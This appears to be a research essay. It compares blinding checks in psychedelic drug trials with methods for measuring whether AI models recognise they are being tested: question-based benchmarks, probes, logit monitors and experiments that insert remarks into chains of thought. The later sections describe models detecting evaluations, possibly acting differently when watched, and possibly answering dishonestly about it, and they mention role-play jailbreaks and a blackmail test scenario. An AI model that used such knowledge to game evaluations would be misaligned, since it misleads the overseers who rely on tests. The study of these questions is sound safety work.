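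In a 1973 trial of the psychedelic DPT against placebo, therapists guessed correctly 78% of the time overall. They were right in 71% of DPT sessions and 86% of placebo sessions, which gives Bang indices of 0.42 and 0.72 if they never answered "don't know". The therapists recognised placebo more easily than DPT, perhaps because some of the DPT doses were low.

The James index can also be falsely reassuring when many people decline to guess. If 60 of 100 participants say they don't know and the other 40 all guess correctly, the index is 0.6, which indicates better blinding than if everyone had guessed at random. The Bang index would be 0.40 in each arm if the two arms answered alike.

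One arm's Bang index can also mislead researchers if they read it alone. If all 100 people in a trial believe they received the drug, the index is 1 in the drug arm and −1 in the placebo arm. Researchers who looked only at the drug arm might conclude that blinding had failed completely, but it worked, because both groups hold the same belief. This can easily happen when the drug is mild and the participants are hopeful. Reporting the raw counts for both arms alongside both Bang indices avoids most of these mistakes.

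### How often trials check

Most psychedelic trials have not asked participants what they think they received. Nayak and colleagues searched for randomised trials of LSD, psilocybin and similar drugs from 1940 to May 2020. They found 86 studies, of which 81 were nominally blinded. Only 14 of those 81 had checked whether the blinding worked, and only 8 of the 14 had asked the participants. Where researchers did check, blinding was generally poor. One 2011 report gave no numbers and stated only that the treatment was "almost always apparent" to participants and investigators.

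In 2026 Diana Orsini, Josh Rosenblat and colleagues at the University of Toronto published a newer review, *Blinding integrity in psychedelic randomized clinical trials*, in JAMA Psychiatry. According to the university's account of the work, *Psychedelics 'promising but not prime time,' say researchers* (Giroday, 2026), 33 of 112 trials (29.5%) had checked their blinding. This is a higher share than Nayak and colleagues found, but the newer review also covers ketamine, MDMA and noribogaine, so the difference does not necessarily mean that researchers now check blinding more often.

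Blinding failed for more than 90% of participants in trials of psilocybin, LSD and ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew from the Amazon, and for as many as 85% in placebo-controlled trials of MDMA. These rates come only from trials that asked participants what they thought they had received. The other 79 trials didn't ask, so their rates are unknown. The rates also don't hold for every trial that did ask. In a 2019 ayahuasca trial, 5 of the 15 people given a placebo drink that caused nausea believed they had received ayahuasca.

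Psychedelic researchers test blinding more often than most of their colleagues do. Huneke, Veronesi and colleagues report in *Expectancy Effects, Failure of Blinding Integrity, and Placebo Response in Trials* that 7.1% of antidepressant trials between 2010 and 2020 assessed blinding, as did 1.6% of antipsychotic trials. Reviews of the antidepressant checks disagree. One found that blinding had held or broken only slightly, while another found that patients and assessors guessed the treatment correctly more often in the drug arms.

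Szigeti and colleagues offer some reasons why trials neglect these checks. Researchers have not agreed on how to collect participants' guesses or how to use them. Some critics also suspect that trialists would rather not find out, since weak blinding casts doubt on a good result. Trials with industry sponsors report blinding less often. Another reason is that the 2010 revision of the CONSORT reporting guideline dropped its request for such checks, partly because of doubts about what the guesses mean.

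### When improvement causes the guess

Those doubts concern the direction of cause and effect. A participant may guess correctly because the drug made the walls seem to move, then become hopeful and feel better as a result. Researchers call this malicious unblinding. In benign unblinding, the participant feels better first and concludes that they must have had the drug. That guess doesn't inflate the drug's measured benefit, although it may still influence a therapist or rater who hears about it. Nayak and colleagues warn that the two can be hard to tell apart.

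The difference in outcomes between participants who guessed right and those who guessed wrong may not be the effect of knowing, because improvement can itself influence guesses. Suppose that, in an invented trial, the drug has no noticeable side effects and hope has no influence on anyone. Sixty of 100 people improve on the drug and 40 of 100 improve on placebo, a real benefit of 20 percentage points. Everyone who improves guesses that they had the drug, and everyone else guesses placebo.

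| Received | Guessed | People | Improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Drug | 60 | 60 |
| Drug | Placebo | 40 | 0 |
| Placebo | Drug | 40 | 40 |
| Placebo | Placebo | 60 | 0 |

In the drug arm, everyone who guessed correctly improved and nobody who guessed wrongly did, so belief seems to determine the outcome even though it had no effect. Comparing drug with placebo among people who made the same guess is also misleading, because it creates the collider bias described earlier. In both arms, everyone who guessed "drug" improved and nobody who guessed "placebo" did, so this comparison shows no benefit from the drug, even though there was one.

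Real trials seldom separate the two explanations so clearly. In *Microdosing with psilocybin mushrooms*, a placebo-controlled study of 34 people, participants reported stronger immediate effects from the mushrooms than from placebo, but only if they had correctly identified what they took. Their belief may have produced the effects. It is at least as likely that the people who felt something identified the dose from what they felt, while those who felt nothing could only guess.

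Asking participants on the evening of the dose which treatment they received means that an improvement three weeks later cannot have caused their answer. People can tell within two hours if they have taken a full dose of psilocybin, so it is fairly safe to assume that the trip gave the treatment away. Even with early answers, though, people who guess right and people who guess wrong are not alike, because those who mistake a full dose for placebo may have responded weakly to it.

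### The correct-guess-rate curve

Szigeti and colleagues proposed using participants' guesses to estimate what a perfectly blinded trial would have found. They sort participants into four groups by what they received and what they guessed, as in the table above. For each group, they use kernel density estimation to fit a smooth curve to the distribution of outcome scores, from which a computer can draw as many new scores as they need.

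They use these scores to build an artificial trial. They draw half the scores from the groups that guessed right and half from the groups that guessed wrong, keeping the original proportions of drug and placebo within each half. Half the guesses are therefore correct, as expected from random guessing. The researchers calculate the drug's benefit, repeat the draw 100 times and average the results. Doing the same with 60% correct guesses, 70% and so on produces the correct-guess-rate curve, which shows how the apparent benefit grows as blinding gets worse.

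The method did well on simulated trials of 230 patients in which 70% of guesses were correct. When the drug had no effect and hope produced all the apparent benefit, an ordinary analysis found a statistically significant benefit in 78% of the trials, and the adjusted analysis did so in 3%. When the drug's true effect was 3 points and hope added to it, the ordinary analysis gave an average of 5.69 points and the adjusted one 3.04. But the simulated patients' guesses depended only on their treatment and on chance, not on whether they were getting better. The simulations therefore show that the method works when unblinding is malicious, and researchers who want to use it on a real trial first have to establish that the unblinding there is malicious.

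Szigeti and colleagues then applied it to data from real microdosers, taken from *Self-blinding citizen science to explore psychedelic microdosing* (Szigeti, Kartner and colleagues, 2021), a study that 191 people completed at home. Participants hid their own microdoses in opaque capsules, used empty capsules as placebos, and labelled them with codes that only the researchers could interpret. They guessed what was in each capsule and were right 72% of the time. The reanalysis used 233 sets of answers from the first week.

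| Outcome | Ordinary difference (p-value) | Adjusted difference (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 11.5 (<0.001) | 6.8 (0.04) |
| Mood | 6.4 (0.02) | 2.7 (0.42) |
| Creativity | 6.4 (0.01) | 2.0 (0.48) |
| Emotional state | 3.2 (0.01) | 1.1 (0.43) |
| Depression | −1.2 (0.04) | −1.1 (0.10) |

A positive number favours the microdose on every row except depression, where a negative number does. All five results were statistically significant before the adjustment, but only the one for energy was afterwards. Szigeti and colleagues conclude that the benefits for mood and creativity were probably false positives, and that a microdose acts much like an active placebo. Scores on computerised tests of thinking hardly changed with the adjustment, as one would expect if hope mainly affects how people rate themselves.

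The results for mood, creativity and emotional state support this reading well, since the differences shrank by more than half. But the estimated benefit for depression barely fell, from 1.2 points to 1.1, and it lost statistical significance mainly because the adjusted estimate is less certain. Szigeti and colleagues also ran equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is small enough to ignore, and all the outcomes that had lost significance passed. However, they set the limit at the amount by which a person's own scores typically vary, and they report that a person's mood varies from day to day by several times the difference between microdose and placebo, so a small real benefit would also pass.

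Szigeti and colleagues suggest that people recognise a microdose partly by feeling more energetic. If so, the outcome is causing the guess, and adjusting for guesses removes some of a real effect, so the true figure for energy could be higher than 6.8. They acknowledge this general risk but argue that unblinding in this study was mostly malicious, because more participants cited sensations than benefits and because the average differences were too small to notice. The second argument is weaker, since a small average difference can include a few people who improved a great deal and guessed accordingly.

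The curve is much less useful for a full dose, because hardly anyone guesses wrong. The method needs a definite guess from everyone, so the six people who were unsure in the invented trial with 50 people per arm are left out. Only two people on the drug believed they had placebo. In an artificial trial of the same size, scores modelled on those two would make up about 9 of the 35 in the drug arm. If one of the two had a bad month for unrelated reasons, the estimate could change considerably.

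The method would still leave beliefs unequal across the arms. About 73% of the artificial drug arm would believe they had the drug, against 64% of the artificial placebo arm, because the method fixes the overall rate of correct guesses at 50%, not the rate in each arm. Szigeti and colleagues warn that results become less reliable as samples shrink and guesses become more accurate. They recommend first running simulations to find out how often the method would err with similar data.

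Other corrections have similar weaknesses. Huneke and colleagues describe one that researchers used in brain stimulation trials. The researchers predicted each patient's improvement from what the patient believed they had received, then tested whether adding the actual treatment made the prediction better. If it did, they took this as a sign of a real effect. But if patients guessed their treatment from their own improvement, this method would also make belief look like the cause of that improvement. Huneke and colleagues conclude that such methods still need validation.

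### Comparing psychedelics with open-label antidepressants

When nearly everyone in a trial knows what they took, their guesses can't be used to work out what a blinded trial would have found, so some researchers compare trials with each other. Szigeti's *Solving psychedelic trials' blinding problem with the Zelen design* defines unblinding bias as the difference between the results of two trials that are identical except that only one is truly blind. Such pairs are rare, so the next best option is to check whether trials with worse blinding find larger benefits. The evidence on this is limited. Huneke and colleagues mention a meta-analysis of antidepressant trials that was inconclusive because only four of the trials had assessed their blinding. In trials of anti-anxiety drugs, benefits were larger where clinicians could tell which treatment patients had received, but two unusual trials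 may account for that.

Williams, Barnett and Szigeti (2026) could not find psychedelic trials with good blinding, so in *Psychedelic Therapy vs Antidepressants for the Treatment of Depression* they compared how much patients improved in psychedelic trials and in antidepressant trials with no blinding (open-label trials). This should be fairer than comparing an unblinded psychedelic with a blinded antidepressant. Their paper is the meta-analysis mentioned earlier as indirect support for the sceptics.

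Williams and colleagues found 8 psychedelic trials with 249 patients and 16 open-label antidepressant trials with 7,921. They compared the change on the Hamilton scale, a standard interview-based measure of depression, from the start of treatment to the main measurement. Both groups improved by about 12 points, according to UCSF, where Szigeti works. The difference was 0.3 points in favour of antidepressants, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.39 points in favour of psychedelics to 1.98 points in favour of antidepressants. Williams and colleagues had predicted that psychedelics would do better. They had also chosen 3 points as the smallest difference a patient would notice, and the whole interval falls within that limit.

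Williams and colleagues checked the reasoning behind the comparison by comparing open-label and blinded trials within each type of treatment. Patients on antidepressants improved by 1.3 points more in open-label trials than in blinded ones (95% CI 0.07 to 2.51). For psychedelics, the difference between open-label and nominally blinded trials was 0.67 points and not statistically significant, which Williams and colleagues take as confirmation that psychedelic trials are always effectively open-label. But the confidence interval for that difference runs from −3.08 to 1.73, so it includes an effect as large as the one for antidepressants. Participants' guesses about which treatment they received are much better evidence that the blinding fails.

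The main objection is that nobody randomly assigned patients to one set of trials or the other. The comparison uses total improvement, which includes any improvement patients would have had without the drug, and that amount can differ between trials. Luke Baxter, a doctor who works on psychedelic trials, examines several such differences in the National Elf Service's *In the Land of the Unblind*.

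One is the timing of the main measurement, which the psychedelic trials took after 3.4 weeks on average and the antidepressant trials after 8.1. Williams and colleagues think this probably helped the psychedelics, but Baxter disagrees. Antidepressants are close to their full effect by six weeks, and Williams and colleagues excluded antidepressant trials that measured the outcome earlier than that. They set no such condition for psychedelics. The longer wait also gave patients on antidepressants more time to recover on their own.

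The choice of trials can also be criticised. Williams and colleagues left out antidepressant trials with fewer than 100 patients, searched only one database, and did not test for publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish favourable results. If small trials with poor results go unpublished more often than large ones, this would favour psychedelics, whose trials averaged about 31 patients, and make the finding harder to dismiss as unfair to them.

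The patients were different too. Some of the psychedelic trials recruited people whose depression had resisted other treatments, which might have made psychedelics look less effective, but excluding those trials didn't change the result. Patients on psychedelics also had psychotherapy as part of the treatment, so the current comparison can't show how much of their improvement came from psilocybin itself. Baxter suggests comparing them with patients who received both an antidepressant and psychotherapy.

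Participants who are equally sure of what they received may also differ in how much they expect it to help. As the example of DMT and salvia showed, expectancy has to match across the groups, and knowing that one has taken psilocybin may inspire far more hope than knowing that one has taken a familiar antidepressant. If so, the comparison still favours psychedelics, which makes their lack of an advantage more striking. Checking this would require measurements of expectancy from both sets of trials.

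The meta-analysis is good evidence against the idea that psychedelics work far better than existing drugs for depression but, as Szigeti told ConsultantLive, it is not evidence that they fail to work. *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns* calls for trials to settle how the two treatments compare. These would randomly assign patients to one or the other, use blinded ratings, and record what patients expect and what they think they received. An earlier trial compared psilocybin directly with the antidepressant escitalopram. Its main measure of depression showed no significant difference at six weeks. Several secondary measures favoured psilocybin, but the trial did not establish that psilocybin was better or that the two were equivalent.

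## Measuring whether a model can tell a test from real use

Researchers can give a language model a version of the guess questionnaire by showing it a transcript of an interaction and asking whether it came from a test or from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) was the first study to do this systematically. It tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, according to *EvalDetectBench*, which builds on that work. The highest AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a more test-like score than a randomly chosen real interaction, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

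### Asking a model about a transcript

*EvalDetectBench* has 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from deployment. It reruns most of the tests on each model, so that the model reads a record of its own behaviour. The deployment transcripts are mainly published coding sessions and chatbot conversations. Their labels are less certain than a trial's record of which capsule each participant took. For example, twenty of them come from a collection of red-team prompts, which people write to provoke harmful answers, and a model that classifies one of those as a test is arguably right.

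The model answers several questions about each transcript. Seventeen of the 20 available questions are direct, such as "Do you think the interaction is from an evaluation of the language model?" The other three avoid the subject and ask, for example, whether a subtly wrong answer would have harmed anyone. The score for a transcript is the share of answers that point to a test:

P(eval) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) ÷ K,

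where K is the number of questions and each v is 1 for "test" and 0 for "real use". If four answers out of five are "test", P(eval) is 0.8.

AUROC then compares the scores of tests and real interactions. Suppose three tests score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and three real interactions score 0.4, 0 and 0. These make nine pairs of one test and one real interaction. The test scores higher in eight, so the AUROC is 8 ÷ 9, or 0.89.

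The researchers chose a separate set of questions for each model. Using a fifth of the transcripts, they tried all 21,699 combinations of up to five questions and kept the one with the highest AUROC. Among that many combinations, some will score well by chance, so they also checked the method on transcripts they hadn't used to choose the questions. On those, the AUROC was 0.90 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.82 for GPT-5.1.

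Across 12 models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. Since none of the 12 came out after March 2026, today's leading models can probably do better.

Smaller models are much worse at telling tests from real use. Nayan and colleagues gave 37 open models the chat transcripts from Needham and colleagues, and 24 of the models beat chance. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by between 0.05 and 0.17, but making it ten times larger raised it by only about 0.07.

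### Who wrote the transcript, and how to word the question

The score also depends on which model took part in the deployment transcripts. *EvalDetectBench* had six models judge real coding sessions involving each of the six, with about 50 sessions for every pairing. All the sessions were real, yet every judge rated those of Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. Their average P(eval) was 0.41, against 0.53 for GPT models and 0.60 for Gemini models. The identity of the model in the transcript explained 11.25% of the variance in scores. A developer could therefore make a new model look better or worse at recognising tests by changing which model's conversations represent deployment.

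The replies cause most of this difference. When the researchers cut each session down to the user's first message and the first reply, sessions with GPT-5.4 scored 0.72 on average. When each judge wrote its own reply to the same messages, the average fell to 0.41. For Opus 4.5 it fell only from 0.57 to 0.49, so the GPT-5.4 requests went from seeming the most natural to seeming the most like tests. Regenerating the last few messages of a transcript did not solve the problem. The researchers recommend using deployment transcripts from the same model family as the model under study. Where there are none, as is usual before a release, they suggest a statistical adjustment, which raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07.

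Results can also depend on which questions are asked. Needham and colleagues picked five that worked well for GPT-4.1 and asked every model the same five. Using a fixed set like this instead of choosing questions for each model lowers AUROC by up to 0.08, though three of the six models compared showed no loss. When questions were chosen for each model, no question appeared in all six final sets.

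The wording of a question can greatly affect whether a model calls a task a test. On two benchmarks of practical work, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the likely motive for the task, but it usually did when asked where the task came from. These answers don't conflict, because a benchmark can contain useful work. One task was to make a spreadsheet of profits and losses, and the instructions included "We will also grade your final message." Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the grading as decisive evidence of a test, while GPT-5.4 reasoned that real work gets reviewed too. Similarly, when participants in a clinical trial guess which treatment they received, the percentage who guess correctly can depend on the treatments listed as options.

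### Priming and honesty

Asking trial participants whether they got the drug may start them looking for clues. The question may also affect their hopes and partly shape their answer if researchers ask again later. With a model, testers can avoid some of this by asking the question in a copy of the transcript after the run has ended, so that it can't affect the behaviour they are scoring.

The drawback is that the answer then describes the copy. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out that a model answering a follow-up question can connect clues from the whole transcript that it had not connected while working. The transcript also includes the model's own conduct, so a refusal may itself suggest a safety test, much as a patient who feels better may conclude that they got the drug.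 Trialists deal with that problem by asking patients to guess their treatment on the day of dosing. The equivalent for a model would be to cut off the transcript just before the decision being tested.

*EvalDetectBench* reports AUROC partly because uniform priming doesn't affect it. In the example with six transcripts, suppose that mentioning evaluation raises every score by 0.2. The tests now score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, and the real interactions 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The order is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.89, although anyone who counts a score above 0.5 as "test" would now misclassify a real interaction. But priming may affect ambiguous transcripts more. If it raised only the real interaction that originally scored 0.4, taking it to 0.8, the AUROC would fall to 0.72. The researchers acknowledge that they can't measure this, because every version of their question primes the model.

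The researchers also assume that models answer honestly, which neither they nor earlier researchers have tested. A patient has little reason to lie about a guess, but a model might if it has learned that developers treat evaluation awareness as a fault. The researchers describe prompted classification as an upper bound on awareness, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked, but this holds only if the model answers honestly.

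### Readings that need no question

The simplest alternative is to search the chain of thought for remarks about being tested, usually with another model as judge. This avoids priming the model but finds only what it writes down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. The rate of spontaneous remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two versions, so a developer who counted only those remarks would have concluded that awareness was falling.

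**Output probabilities.** A model may come close to writing such a remark and then write something else. *Logits as a New Monitor for Evaluation Awareness* (2026), by Santiago Aranguri of the research company Goodfire, describes a way to measure how close it came. At the end of each sentence in the chain of thought, the method adds the words "The user might be testing" and records the probability that the model would have produced each word. If these probabilities were 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, multiplying them would give 0.0018 for the whole phrase. A phrase that rare might not appear in hundreds of runs, but a researcher can compare its probability on two prompts without waiting for the model to write it.

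For Kimi K2.5, this score separated prompts in a safety benchmark from ordinary chats with an AUROC of 0.79 after a single run, while counting remarks over 100 runs gave 0.75. Whether a particular run contained a remark explained 0.4% of the variance in the score, compared with 24.9% for whether the prompt ever led to one in 100 runs. So when a prompt can lead to a remark, whether one appears in a given run seems to be largely chance.

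This method fails if a model has learned never to write such sentences. It also measures the probability of only one sentence at a time, and the result depends on which sentence is chosen. The probability of "The user might be testing" barely correlated (0.08) with that of "This is a fictional scenario". The benchmark prompts concern threats to national security and public safety, which are rare in ordinary chats, so part of the separation between the two may reflect the subject rather than recognition of a test.

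**Linear probes.** A probe can detect information that the model is not about to state. Heidari and colleagues built theirs from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in wording such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They subtracted the average activations for one kind of prompt from those for the other to get a direction inside the model, then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along it. At the best layer of each of the six models, these scores separated an honesty benchmark from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7, but at some layers they did worse than chance.

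Across all six models and every layer, the rank correlation between the probe scores and the amount of stated awareness stayed below 0.19, and in four models the highest correlation was no better than random directions achieved. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that models detect tests without saying so. The researchers calculated the correlation only on prompts from the honesty benchmark, all of which are tests, and the models hardly ever mentioned being tested. With so few remarks to predict, even a perfect probe would reach only about 0.41 in the model that made the most remarks and about 0.07 in the one that made the fewest, if each answer counts separately.

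The neuron experiment by Feng and colleagues suggests that a model's remarks about tests are connected to a probe's reading of its test awareness. Suppressing the neurons behind the remarks lowered the reading more than suppressing random neurons did, even before the model had begun to reason, when it had made no remarks. Feng and colleagues caution that a lower reading means less awareness only if the probe measures awareness.

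**Natural-language readings.** Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic train one copy of a model to describe an activation in a paragraph, and another to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. A more accurate reconstruction means the text captured more of the activation's content. They took 50 random points from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses, produced a description for each point, and counted the response as showing test awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model did not mention a test in its reasoning during that run.

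By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test. The method counted two of 50 real coding sessions as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. When the researchers had Claude rewrite test prompts to be more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations they tried.

These descriptions often contain invented details, so the researchers trust broad themes more than specific claims. They also say that the percentages don't measure the model's degree of belief. A response counts as aware if even one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test, so small error rates can inflate the results. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, about 5% of responses would count as aware. The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail scenario, it found less awareness than the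 model openly stated, because 50 points cover little of a response thousands of words long.

None of these methods can be checked against a right answer, because nobody can directly observe what a model has recognised. As a substitute, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it treats a prompt as a test, and not to discuss in its reasoning whether the prompt is a test. The symbol behaved roughly as intended. When the instructions stated that the interaction was not an evaluation, the symbol appeared in fewer than 1% of answers on every benchmark where they tried this.

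They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's activations before it appeared. The best linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts. The best result, 0.717, came from a method that translates activations into the words they make more likely. A model trained to answer questions about activations reached 0.632. A probe built with the same earlier method that Heidari and colleagues used scored 0.485, no better than guessing.

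The study tested only one model, and the model's habit was artificial. The researchers also fitted their detectors to the original model and then applied them to the retrained one, and the retraining may have changed the patterns they were built to detect. Even so, the results are a good reason not to treat a low probe score as proof that a model failed to notice a test.

### Recognising a test or recognising a format

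Benchmark questions tend to look like exam questions, unlike real users' messages, so a detector could separate the two perfectly by layout alone. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, checked this with Llama-3.1-8B by varying a prompt's purpose and format independently. A language model rewrote real users' requests as exam questions, and opening lines from a dialogue benchmark served as tests in casual form. The table gives the share of prompts that two probes classified as tests.

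| Probe trained on | Tests, exam format | Tests, casual | Real requests, casual | Real requests, exam format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-format tests and casual requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The conventionally trained probe responded almost entirely to format. Rewriting the real requests in formal, academic prose without the exam layout barely changed its response, so tone was not the cause.

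It is doubtful, contrary to Devbunova's conclusion, that the probe trained on all four kinds learned to recognise the purpose of a prompt. The first line of an everyday dialogue contains little to show that it came from a benchmark, so a probe that identifies every one has more likely learned the style of that particular collection. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from two well-known safety benchmarks as a test, though a probe that had learned the general idea would be expected to.

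Asking models directly has the same problem. When Nayan and colleagues gave 32 models prompts from this crossed design, the best AUROC was 0.622. The instruction-trained version of Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508, and that of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Both had apparently been sorting by format. Probes did better in another of their experiments, with AUROC above 0.98 on rewritten prompts for which the models' own answers fell below chance. Only one of 15 correlations between their measures of awareness was statistically significant, so a model's result on one measure does little to predict its result on another.

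However, exam format can be a valid clue. Multiple-choice questions usually come from tests, and a model may rely on that just as a trial patient who sees the walls move infers that they took the drug. Donnelly and colleagues' trained model produced its symbol on 99.7% of questions in a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark but on only 5.0% of the harmful requests in a safety benchmark. A detector that responds to exam format may therefore correctly identify what the model recognises in an exam but be useless for most safety tests, which don't look like exams.

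Researchers have to vary one clue at a time to find out which one a model is using. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran summaries of its staff's real coding tasks through its simulated test environment. If a model still recognises a test, the clue must come from the environment, since the tasks are real. In a later set of sabotage tests, UK AISI found that every model it tried could reliably tell its scenarios from deployment data when asked.

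### Noticing a test and knowing what it tests

A model may notice that its surroundings are artificial without working out what the testers want to know. Aditya and Gerson, writing on the Alignment Forum, call this simulation awareness. They reserve "evaluation awareness" for cases where the model infers which property is under test and adjusts its behaviour. This definition is narrower than the usual one and includes evaluation gaming. They separate the two because a model that suspects a simulation but hasn't inferred its purpose has no clear way to game it.

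They apply this to a scenario in which Kimi K2.5 has to improve a funding email for a company and discovers that the company's main client uses the product to monitor an ethnic minority. The model sometimes remarked that this might be a test, but it behaved much the same whether or not it did, so they classify the remarks as simulation awareness. One passage they quote doesn't fit that classification, because the model calls the situation "a test scenario about ethical decision-making in AI", which is a fairly good guess at the purpose. Unchanged behaviour can't show that a model failed to infer the purpose, since it may have inferred it and behaved the same way anyway.

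Measuring the two separately would settle such cases better than observing behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues did this for the original Qwen3.5-27B, counting remarks recognising a test question separately from remarks recognising an intention to evaluate the model. A single awareness rate would have combined them. On the multiple-choice knowledge benchmark, 34.5% of responses contained the first kind of remark and none contained the second. On the harmful requests, the figures were 0.5% and 14.0%.

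*EvalDetectBench* tests only whether a model can tell that a transcript comes from a test. A fuller questionnaire would also have the model describe the test's purpose in its own words, so that testers could score the answer against their actual aim. OpenAI found that agents responded to a description of a test's purpose but hardly at all to being told about the test itself, which suggests that the answer about purpose may be the more useful one.

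### A blinding index for each condition

AUROC summarises how well a model separates tests from real use, but it hides how often the model takes each for a test. The Bang index, correct guesses minus wrong ones divided by all answers, keeps that information, and testers can calculate it once for tests and once for deployment. They would need to let the model answer "can't tell", which the yes-or-no questions in *EvalDetectBench* do not. Here are two invented models, each asked about 200 transcripts of either kind:

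| Model | Transcripts | "Test" | "Real use" | "Can't tell" | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tests | 150 | 30 | 20 | 0.60 |
| A | Deployment | 60 | 120 | 20 | 0.30 |
| B | Tests | 190 | 6 | 4 | 0.92 |
| B | Deployment | 170 | 24 | 6 | −0.73 |

Model B labels nearly everything a test, like trial participants who all believe they received the drug, so it seems far more aware than model A when judged on tests alone. The average of the two indices shows how well each model separates tests from real use, and it is 0.45 for A and about 0.10 for B.

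The rates behind the indices also matter for judging a safety result. In the earlier worked example, the error in a test was the effect of belief on behaviour multiplied by the difference between how often the model believed it was being tested in tests and in real use. That difference is 45 percentage points for A (75% minus 30%) and 10 for B (95% minus 85%). If belief affected both models equally, a test of A would be more misleading, provided the models' answers matched what they had believed during the runs.

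Priming affects this index more than it affects AUROC. If the wording of a question leads the model to answer "test" more often in both conditions, the index rises for tests and falls for deployment. The average of the two changes less, and not at all if the shift is the same size in both conditions. Testers should therefore report both indices, the raw counts and the AUROC, and repeat the measurement with differently worded questions.

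They should also break the indices down by format. For the probe with the usual training in Devbunova's table, the index is 0.98 for tests in exam format and −1.00 for tests in casual format. For real requests, it is 1.00 in casual format and −0.89 in exam format. With equal numbers of each format, the overall index would be close to zero for both tests and real requests, so the probe's results would look like chance although it was sorting almost perfectly by format.

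The margin of error must be calculated from the number of transcripts. Five answers about one transcript all depend on the same text, so they can't be counted as separate observations the way five patients' guesses can. Nayan and colleagues account for this by resampling whole transcripts when they test whether a model beats chance, and the same procedure would give a confidence interval for each index.

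## Measuring whether recognising a test changes what a model does

Questionnaires and probes can measure how often a model recognises a test, but not whether this changes its behaviour. Measuring that requires an experiment, because the runs in which a model mentions a test also differ from its other runs in other ways. Several groups ran such experiments in 2025 and 2026, many by editing the chain of thought, and their results conflict.

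### Inserting and removing remarks about tests

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Faking*, gave 17 models 313 harmful requests, each wrapped in a role-play jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round safety training). They then made each model begin its reasoning with a fixed statement that the user seemed to be evaluating the model's safety, ending with the words "So I should". This opening raised the share of safe responses by 33 percentage points on average, and from 9% to 96% for QwQ-32B.

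The 33 points probably reflect the wording of the opening more than the effect of recognising a test, although Fan and colleagues conclude that recognising a test drives safer behaviour. The opening mentions safety and boundaries, and "So I should" leads naturally to a resolution to be careful. Fan and colleagues describe no comparison with a similar opening that leaves out the test. They also report that models with fewer than 32 billion parameters almost never change their behaviour because of a test, yet the opening raised the safe share of one 7-billion-parameter model from 34% to 90%.

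Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) tested eight open models on four benchmarks of 500 items each, covering safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions. In one experiment they took chains of thought that didn't mention a test, inserted a sentence that did, and let the model continue from there. They added the missing control by inserting, at the same point, a sentence of reflection that had nothing to do with tests.

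A remark inserted about a third of the way through the model's reasoning had almost no effect. Jonnalagadda (2026), in *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*, reports a Cohen's ω of at most 0.06, where 0.1 is conventionally small and 0.3 medium. Inserting the remark before the model began reasoning had a larger effect, moving political answers 11.3 percentage points towards a noncommittal reply (ω = 0.27), compared with an ω of 0.01 for the later insertion on the same benchmark.

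Knecht and colleagues also removed remarks by cutting the chain of thought just before the first one and having the model rewrite the rest, up to 20 times, until it finished without a remark. As a control, they cut just after the first remark. The effects were again small, with ω at most 0.12. In unedited runs, answers differed by at most 3.7 points between runs that contained a remark and runs that didn't.

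Aranguri and Joseph Bloom (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in a joint study by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute. They found that models which mentioned a test often behaved more safely. To find out whether the remark caused this, they studied Kimi K2.5 on FORTRESS, a benchmark of requests that threaten national security or public safety. Zhuang and Aranguri describe the method, which compares many continuations generated from just before a remark with many generated from just after it. If 40% of the first set and 55% of the second ended in refusal, the remark would have raised refusals by 15 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, the remark did raise refusals.

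### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The choice of model can't be the whole explanation, because Knecht and colleagues also tested Kimi K2.5. But it does matter, since Qwen3-32B accounted for most of the change they saw on the safety benchmark, and every other model had an ω below 0.08.

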